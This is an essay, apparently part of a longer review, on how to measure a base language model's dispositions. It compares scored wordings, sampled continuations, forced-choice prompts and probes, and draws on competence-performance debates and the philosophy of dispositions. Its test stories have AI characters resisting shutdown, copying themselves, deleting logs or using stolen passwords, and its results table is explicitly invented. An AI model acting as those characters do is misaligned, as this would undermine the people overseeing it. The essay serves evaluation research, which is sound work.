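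Open-ended continuations are harder to cover with prepared answers than decision words are. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped the ones with similar text. Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 groups per question in its base version and 3.58 in its post-trained version. If all the groups for a question were equally likely, these averages would imply about 58 possible groups for the base model and about four for the post-trained model. On that rough assumption, scoring one prepared answer would cover less than 2% of the base model's answers and about a quarter of the post-trained model's, even if the answer got credit for its whole group.

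However, Liu put two answers in the same group if their sets of adjacent letter pairs overlapped by at least 40%, so paraphrases often landed in different groups. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, the post-trained model's answers formed a single group 40% of the time by this method, and 79% of the time when a program compared their meanings. The base model's 9.26 groups probably also separate many paraphrases, but Liu's count doesn't show how many.

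The count also depends on answer length. The main runs capped answers at 40 tokens, and raising the cap to 200 on 50 of the questions increased the post-trained model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30. Long answers may differ in more ways, but they also share fewer letter pairs by chance. The large gap between base and post-trained versions is partly specific to Qwen. Mistral 7B went from 9.28 groups to 8.01 after two stages of post-training, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 9.46 to 9.31. All three base models averaged more than nine groups in ten samples, so a single scored completion would leave out most of what any of them writes.

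### A design with three readouts on the same items

The author's design below combines parts of these studies with the checks described in earlier sections, and it has not been tested as a whole. Each item is a short story that stops just before an AI character acts, with two outcomes defined in advance, such as refusing and complying. The researcher measures the same base model in three ways.

1. Draw 200 continuations of each story at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p sampling, and make them long enough for the character to act. A judge model sorts them into refusing, complying and unclear, and a person checks some of its decisions.
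2. Score several short wordings of each outcome as continuations of the story and add up their probabilities. The wordings should come from a separate batch of samples, so that the list doesn't depend on which phrases occur to the researcher. No wording should be the beginning of another.
3. Put the story in a forced choice that asks what the character does next. Use several prompts, each with the options in both orders, and give a few solved examples on unrelated topics first. Record how much probability the two letters hold before rescaling.

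The raw sums from the second step set limits on the true probabilities. If the refusal wordings add up to 0.30 and the compliance wordings to 0.10, the model refuses in at least 30% of its continuations and at most 90%, because the remaining 60% could belong to either outcome. The limits hold only if the outcome always matches the wording, but a character may refuse in one sentence and comply two sentences later.

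The next table shows invented results for four stories. The forced-choice column gives the probability of the refusal letter when refusal is the first option and when it is the second. The two option letters together get over 90% of the probability in every case.

| Story | Scored wordings, refuse / comply | Forced choice, refusal first / second | Samples, refuse / comply / unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
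| Shutdown | 0.30 / 0.10 | 90% / 10% | 58% / 20% / 22% |
| Copying itself | 0.02 / 0.01 | 70% / 66% | 12% / 61% / 27% |
| Deleting a log | 0.09 / 0.45 | 15% / 21% | 14% / 70% / 16% |
| Using a stolen password | 0.36 / 0.09 | 72% / 68% | 18% / 60% / 22% |

All three readouts agree on the log story. In the shutdown story, scoring and sampling both favor refusal by about three to one, but in the forced choice the model picks whichever option comes first. Averaging the two orders therefore gives 50%, which reflects option position and shouldn't count as a neutral judgment.

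In the copying story, the scored wordings favor refusal by two to one, but they cover only 3% of the probability, so they don't conflict with the samples, in which the character usually complies. The forced choice does conflict with the samples, because the model picks refusal whichever option comes first.

The password story contains an error. The refusal wordings alone have a total probability of 36%, so about 36% of the samples should begin with a refusal, but the judge found only 18%. With 200 samples, chance would rarely move the result by more than seven points. Possible causes are characters who refuse and then give in, a mistake by the judge, or a mismatch between how the software tokenizes the text for scoring and for sampling.

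An average over the four stories would hide these differences, so the report should give results for each item. For every pair of readouts, it should state how many items they favor the same outcome on, how many they disagree on, and how many are left out because a readout was uninformative. Here, scoring and sampling agree on two stories and disagree on the password story, with the copying story left out because its scored wordings cover so little probability. The forced choice and sampling agree on one story and disagree on two, with the shutdown story left out. With enough items, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, is also useful. The 80% cutoff of Shapira and colleagues suits single decision words, but few open-ended stories would pass it, so for stories it is better to report the probability covered by the wordings than to drop those below a cutoff.

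Statistical uncertainty should reflect the number of stories as well as the number of samples. Haseeb and Tahir had 144 responses per model but only nine prompts, so they estimated uncertainty by resampling prompts and keeping all the responses to each. They estimated that replacing five heads lowered the medical model's misalignment rate by 16.0 points, with a 95% interval from 5.6 to 27.1. More samples from the same nine prompts would narrow such an interval only to a limited extent.

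The design also needs ordinary stories with known endings to test the forced-choice format, and stories about harmless rules to control for general trouble with instructions. To compare a base model with its post-trained version, the researcher should run each model in both plain text and the chat format.

Two hundred samples are too few to measure how often a model shows a rare behavior. Adding the probabilities of different wordings of that behavior can still give a lower limit on how often it occurs, if the researcher has found wordings the model uses.

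## Competence, performance and which reading counts as the disposition

When readouts disagree about a story with no answer key, a researcher has to decide which of them, if any, shows the model's disposition, meaning its tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Linguists have a similar problem with people, whose behavior is an imperfect guide to what they know, so they distinguish competence from performance. Several researchers have borrowed this distinction for language models, but they disagree about how it applies.

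### Competence and performance in people

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, their use of it on a particular occasion. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died), but most readers lose track of it. The usual explanation is that they know how to put one clause inside another but run out of working memory. Given more time, they often work the sentence out, which suggests that they already had the knowledge.

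Good performance can also mislead about competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, contrast a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. They argue that people who study language models readily question whether a success shows competence, but seldom question whether a failure shows a lack of it.

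The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines, and argued that researchers must carefully control the conditions for both. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that shows why. Lakretz and others (2022) found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had read.

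Millière and Rathkopf define both terms without mentioning knowledge, so that they don't presuppose a human mind. Performance is how well a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. An obstacle lies outside a competence if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The demands of prompts that ask for grammaticality judgments are an obstacle of this kind, because a system could track grammar without being able to discuss it.

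This definition works for grammar and arithmetic, but it doesn't transfer directly to dispositions. There is no standard of success for how often a base model should continue a story with a refusal, so no readout can fail to meet one. The idea of ideal conditions still applies, but the researcher has to specify them.

### Whether a model's competence can differ from its behavior

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, denies that language models have a competence separate from their performance. He was answering Steven Piantadosi, who had proposed the models as serious theories of human language. Katzir holds that "their behavior directly reflects their competence", so a model that misreads a sentence has flawed knowledge. When he asked GPT-3.5 about a nested sentence like the one above, it called the sentence nonsensical. It gave the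 same answer when he told it to think longer, whereas a person might have recovered.

Hu and Levy take his point to be that the weights, the architecture and the preceding text fully determine a model's next-token distribution, which the model computes every time it runs. This is true, but it holds for each context separately. The same weights give one distribution after a bare sentence and another after a question about that sentence, and the fact that both are fully determined doesn't show which one reflects the model's competence.

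More time can also help a model. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that the standard network design can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and experiments in which models did better when they could write more reasoning first. Katzir could reply that the written reasoning is new input, so the model is responding to a different text. An experimental model that Geiping and others described in 2025 avoids this objection because it can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. The researchers tested it on a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars, whose writer "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With the same input, "jars" had the higher log-probability after a few repetitions, and "glow sticks" did after more.

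That example is also a problem for Hu and Levy's proposal that if language models have a competence-performance distinction, its natural place is between string probabilities (competence) and answers to prompts (performance). On this view, a model that fails a judgment prompt may have the relevant information in its probabilities but be unable to use it in an answer. This fits the smaller models in their experiments and in later ones, for which direct scoring was usually more accurate than prompting. But the choice between "jars" and "glow sticks" was also made by direct scoring, and it was wrong until the model had done enough computation. String probabilities, like answers, can therefore understate what a model can do.

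Larger models are a further difficulty for the view that string probabilities are the competence, since many of them are more accurate when asked to judge sentences than when researchers score the sentences by probability. If that view were right, these models would be performing better than their competence allows. It is simpler to treat both measures as performance, which leaves open where the competence is.

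### Competence inside the network

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, place competence in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. They studied the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B with minimal pairs in English, Chinese and German. Some pairs tested grammar ("Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter"), and others tested meaning ("Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks"). For each sentence, they recorded the activations at the last token in every layer. They trained a probe to separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences and tested it on sentences it had not seen.

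A probe can sometimes succeed without using anything the model has learned. To allow for this, He and colleagues trained a second probe on random numbers, with one fixed set of numbers for each sentence, and used its score as a correction:

corrected score = probe score × [ 1 + (0.5 − random score) / 0.5 ]

If the random probe scores 0.5, the correction changes nothing. If it scores 0.6, a probe score of 0.97 drops to 0.78.

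On syntax, the corrected score was 97% and judgment prompts scored 56.1%, with direct scoring in between. Instruction training made judgment prompts more accurate on grammar but hardly changed the probe scores. He et al. infer that this training mostly improved the models' ability to use linguistic knowledge they already had, and suggest treating the probe as the ground truth for competence.

That claim is too strong, because the comparison favors the probe. The probe learned from labeled sentences much like the test sentences, while the other two readouts had no labels. The random numbers contain no information about a sentence's words, so the correction doesn't show whether the probe relies on a superficial cue, such as a word that appears mostly in the bad sentences. The correction can also raise a score, because a random score below 0.5 makes the multiplier greater than one. A corrected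 score of 97% is therefore not the share of sentences classified correctly, and it can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 56.1%.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, use a simpler probe and a harder test. They average the activations of grammatical sentences, do the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtract:

θ = average (grammatical) − average (ungrammatical)

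Once the activations are centered on zero, the probe labels a sentence with activations x as grammatical if θ · x is positive. Li and Kim fitted this probe to example sentences from linguistics publications and tested it on BLiMP, so it couldn't learn patterns peculiar to the BLiMP sentences. They used 25 base models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. The probe was clearly better than chance on 94% of BLiMP's 67 tests for the largest Qwen3 model they used, but on only 13% for the smallest model, from the Pythia family.

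They also checked whether the probe was only detecting probability. They fitted probes to a sample whose grammatical sentences came from the least probable fifth of the available sentences and whose ungrammatical ones came from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to call probable sentences ungrammatical and so do badly on new sentences. Accuracy dropped by no more than 3.19 percentage points in any model.

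This result counts against another of Katzir's claims, that a model can judge whether a sentence is good only by how likely it is. He asked ChatGPT to continue "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday", and it preferred the ungrammatical "are" to the unlikely but grammatical "destroys". Li and Kim's findings don't explain that mistake, but they show that base models' activations contain information about grammar that is separate from probability.

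However, the signal is modest. In the five models where the signal was strongest, the successful probes were right about 67% of the time on English sentences. When the probe compared the sentences in each pair, as direct scoring does, its accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below direct scoring to 6.9 points above it, and it did better in larger models. Some kinds of grammatical error were easier to detect with the probe and others with probabilities, so Li and Kim treat the two methods as complementary.

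A probe can find information that the model never uses, as the study of hidden knowledge about facts illustrated. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, therefore define competence by which information the model uses. Some properties of a task's input should determine the answer and others should not. In "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates", the verb depends on whether the subject is plural, not on the phrase between the commas. Davies and colleagues train a probe to detect a property, change the activations until the probe detects a different value, and let the network finish its computation. A model is competent to the extent that its output changes when they alter a property that should matter and stays the same when they alter one that shouldn't.

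Researchers tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill gaps in text, using 14 tasks about relations between words. The method requires knowing in advance which properties ought to determine the answer. Nobody knows which properties those are for a story about an AI facing shutdown, but a researcher can still change activations and see which readouts change.

### Production and comprehension

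Pasternak compares string probabilities to production and judgment prompts to comprehension, on the idea that a language model may use different knowledge to interpret its input and to generate its output. He therefore doubts that there has to be one true indicator of its language ability. He also considers the opposing view, that a model judges sentences using facts it has learned about language, much as someone might know a bread recipe, and that only string probabilities measure its real linguistic ability. He replies that even if Song and colleagues are right that a model's judgments don't report its own probabilities, the judgments may still reflect an equally important part of its ability.

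The analogy is loose, because both readouts involve both activities. To score a sentence, the model processes each word before predicting the next, and with a judgment prompt, the researcher reads the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Both readouts apply the same next-token function to different texts. The instruction training of Pasternak's models may have given them separate habits for answering questions. In a base model, the clearest difference between the two readouts is the text that comes before the measurement.

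### Stimuli, manifestations and masks

Philosophers describe dispositions in terms of what a thing would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing about an object's actual behavior is ever necessary for it to have a disposition, so a fragile glass may never break. Calling a sugar cube soluble roughly means that it would dissolve (the manifestation) if someone put it in water (the stimulus condition). On the simplest analysis, a thing has a disposition exactly when it would produce the manifestation under the stimulus condition.

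That analysis has well-known counterexamples. David Lewis (1997) imagined a sorcerer who protects a fragile glass by planning to change its structure the moment anything strikes it. The glass is fragile now, although it wouldn't break if struck. Philosophers call this a fink. A mask blocks the manifestation but leaves the disposition in place. For example, arsenic is still poisonous when someone swallows it with an antidote, and *Teleological Dispositions* gives a similar example. The reverse case is a mimicker, which produces the manifestation without the disposition. A sturdy box packed with explosives may fly apart when struck without being fragile.

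Lewis revised the analysis to require that the object keep the internal property responsible for the disposition. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if it were struck and kept its present structure. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* credits this change with solving the problem of finks. Masks remain a problem because arsenic keeps its chemical properties but still doesn't kill a person who has taken the antidote.

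Another option is to describe the stimulus in more detail. According to *Minkish dispositions*, Lewis first translates an everyday word into an explicit stimulus and manifestation, then analyzes the result as a statement about what would happen. For example, "poisonous" could become "disposed to kill a person who swallows it without an antidote".

The same two steps can clarify claims about language models. "This model tends to resist shutdown" doesn't specify a stimulus. A more explicit version is that the model is disposed to write a refusal when it continues a story from a certain set at temperature 1. Since sampling is random, the second step gives a probability, such as a 58% chance that a continuation drawn under those conditions would contain a refusal.

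The counterexamples have parallels in readouts:

- **Masks.** Adding a space to the end of a prompt stopped GPT-2 from completing the proverb about the one-eyed man, although its weights hadn't changed.
- **Mimickers.** A model that always picks the first option appears to favor refusal when refusal comes first.
- **Finks.** Training a model to judge its own answers before measuring its disposition changes the weights. RankAlign, for instance, halved one model's accuracy in generating answers to trivia questions.

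To call something a mask, a researcher needs some idea of the normal conditions. These were easy to identify for the proverb, because everyone can see how it should continue, but they are harder to identify when a chat model refuses to answer survey questions about its opinions. The refusals are a mask if the researcher wants to know which option the model would otherwise favor, but they are the disposition itself if the question is how the product responds to users.

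### Each readout under its own stimulus

The table describes the readouts in these terms for the shutdown story.

| Readout | Stimulus | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | the story | the probabilities of the chosen wordings |
| Sampled generation | the story and a decoding rule | a written continuation |
| Judgment prompt | the story and a question, often with options | an answer, or the probability of one |
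| Probe | the story | activations, which a trained classifier labels |

Direct scoring and sampling at temperature 1 use the same stimulus, so they measure the same disposition. A gap between their results suggests that the scoring left out some wordings or that there was a measurement error. A judgment prompt uses a different stimulus, so its answer can differ from theirs even when all the measurements are correct.

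A single disposition can have several stimuli and manifestations, in which case it is called multi-track. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, counts them among the problem cases for a theory of dispositions. Belief is a common example of a multi-track disposition. Mumford (1998) writes in *Dispositions* that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. Someone who believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella, say "yes" when asked if it is raining, and call off a picnic.

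The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has developed a version of this account in which believing something means fitting, closely enough, a typical profile of actions, feelings and patterns of thought. People can fit part of the profile, and then there may be no plain yes-or-no answer to whether they have the belief. On this account, the imagined model that usually writes "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, but usually answers "no" when asked whether Canberra is the capital, fits one part of the profile and not another. That description is accurate as it stands, so nobody has to choose which readout shows what the model really believes. Only the behavioral part of the account carries over to models without argument, since these tests don't measure feelings.

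### Choosing the readout to fit the claim

One way to resolve the disagreement is to choose the measurement according to the claim. To test a claim about what a model will write, a researcher would sample from it with the decoding rule that people will use. To test whether the model gives more support to one text than to another, they would score the texts directly, and to test what it will assert when asked, they would use a judgment prompt. This approach requires no assumptions about a hidden state. It also lets the researcher report that a model writes refusals but predicts, when asked, that it will comply, without calling either result an error.

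The main weakness of treating each readout as a measure of only its own stimulus is that researchers usually make claims beyond the prompts they tested. They study how a base model continues 50 stories to predict what it will do with others, or what it will do after it becomes an assistant. If this approach were right, there would be no reason to expect such predictions to work. It can also excuse a faulty readout, since even a forced-choice test dominated by option order correctly measures how the model answers that test.

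The categories also overlap, because a model can assert something in sampled text without being asked a yes/no question. In a story, the assertion may belong to a character. "What the model asserts" therefore does not specify a readout until the researcher says who is speaking and what they are replying to.

### Evidence for one underlying state

The alternative is that all three readouts reflect one internal state, such as a representation of AI characters as defiant, but each distorts it differently. This is a stronger claim than saying that they all use the same weights. If it is true, findings from one readout will carry over to the others.

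| Test | Expected if one state drives the readouts | Expected if the dispositions are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare readouts item by item after correcting known distortions | strong agreement | disagreement remains |
| Change one internal representation | all readouts shift in the same direction | some readouts don't move |
| Train the model through one readout | the others follow | the change stays with the trained readout |

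The first test has to allow for noise. Even if two readouts measure the same state, unreliable measurements make the correlation between them weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of readout 1 × reliability of readout 2)

A readout's reliability is the correlation between two versions of it that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the wording of a question. Song and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.25 between judgments and scores. If both readouts had a reliability of 0.3, a correlation of 0.25 would imply a true correlation of about 0.83, which would be consistent with both reflecting a single state. If both had a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation would be only about 0.28. This correction accounts only for random error. A bias that affects every version of a readout, such as a preference for short answers, would make the readout look reliable,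 so researchers need to correct for it separately.

They also found that a model's judgments predicted its own scores no better than a similar model's. This is only weak evidence against a single state, because two models trained on the same text could have learned nearly the same state.

The second test is more direct because it changes the supposed cause. Haseeb and Tahir replaced attention heads, which lowered both the relative score of harmful text and the rate at which the models wrote it, but they replaced different heads for each measurement and didn't use judgment prompts. A better test would make one change, apply all three readouts to the same stories, and compare the effects with those of equally large changes to unrelated representations. If the change shifted scores and samples but not judgments, that would suggest the judgments have a separate source.

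Evidence from training is mixed. Training on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs changed a base model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but the effect on the stories the model writes is unknown. The gains from RankAlign carried over to some other tasks but not all.

None of this shows that a single state underlies all three readouts, so for now it is safer to limit each claim to the readout it is based on. A researcher who wants to conclude from a model's multiple-choice answers that it will write fewer harmful stories needs to show that the two are linked in that model.

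### How context changes a base model's disposition

Both approaches are harder to apply to a base model, because it can continue many kinds of text and the prompt affects which kind it continues. Its chance of writing a refusal is an average over those kinds:

P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(kind of text | prompt) × P(refusal | kind of text, prompt)

Suppose the AI characters a model writes refuse shutdown 70% of the time in science fiction and 10% of the time in company reports. After a story opening, the model treats the text as science fiction with 90% probability and as a company report with 10% probability, so it writes a refusal 64% of the time. A question after the story makes the text look more like a workplace training exercise, and the probability that the model treats it as science fiction falls to 30%. If the refusal rates within each kind of text stay the same, the chance that the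 model predicts refusal falls to 28%.

The two readouts point in opposite directions, although the same two tendencies explain both. A researcher who saw only the 64% and the 28% might wrongly conclude that the model has separate dispositions for writing and judging. To check, the researcher can state the kind of text in both prompts, such as "an excerpt from a novel", and see whether the gap closes. Agreement can also mislead, since two readouts with different tendencies could both average 64% by chance.

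This also affects the claim that samples show what a model will write. The 64% applies to that story opening, and a heading such as "Quarterly safety report" could lower it sharply. A general claim about the model therefore needs a defined set of prompts and a reason for choosing that set. Tice and colleagues' alignment prior needs the same, because the persona in the prompt is part of what the model responds to.

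Lampinen's remedy of adding examples to the prompt can distort a test of dispositions. Examples in a grammar test show the model what the task is without changing which answers are correct, but examples of obedient AI characters may make the next character more obedient. The researcher would then be measuring the effect of the examples along with the tendency the model had without them. Examples on unrelated topics reduce this problem, but they also make the prompt resemble a particular kind of text, such as a quiz, which may have its own typical answers about AI.
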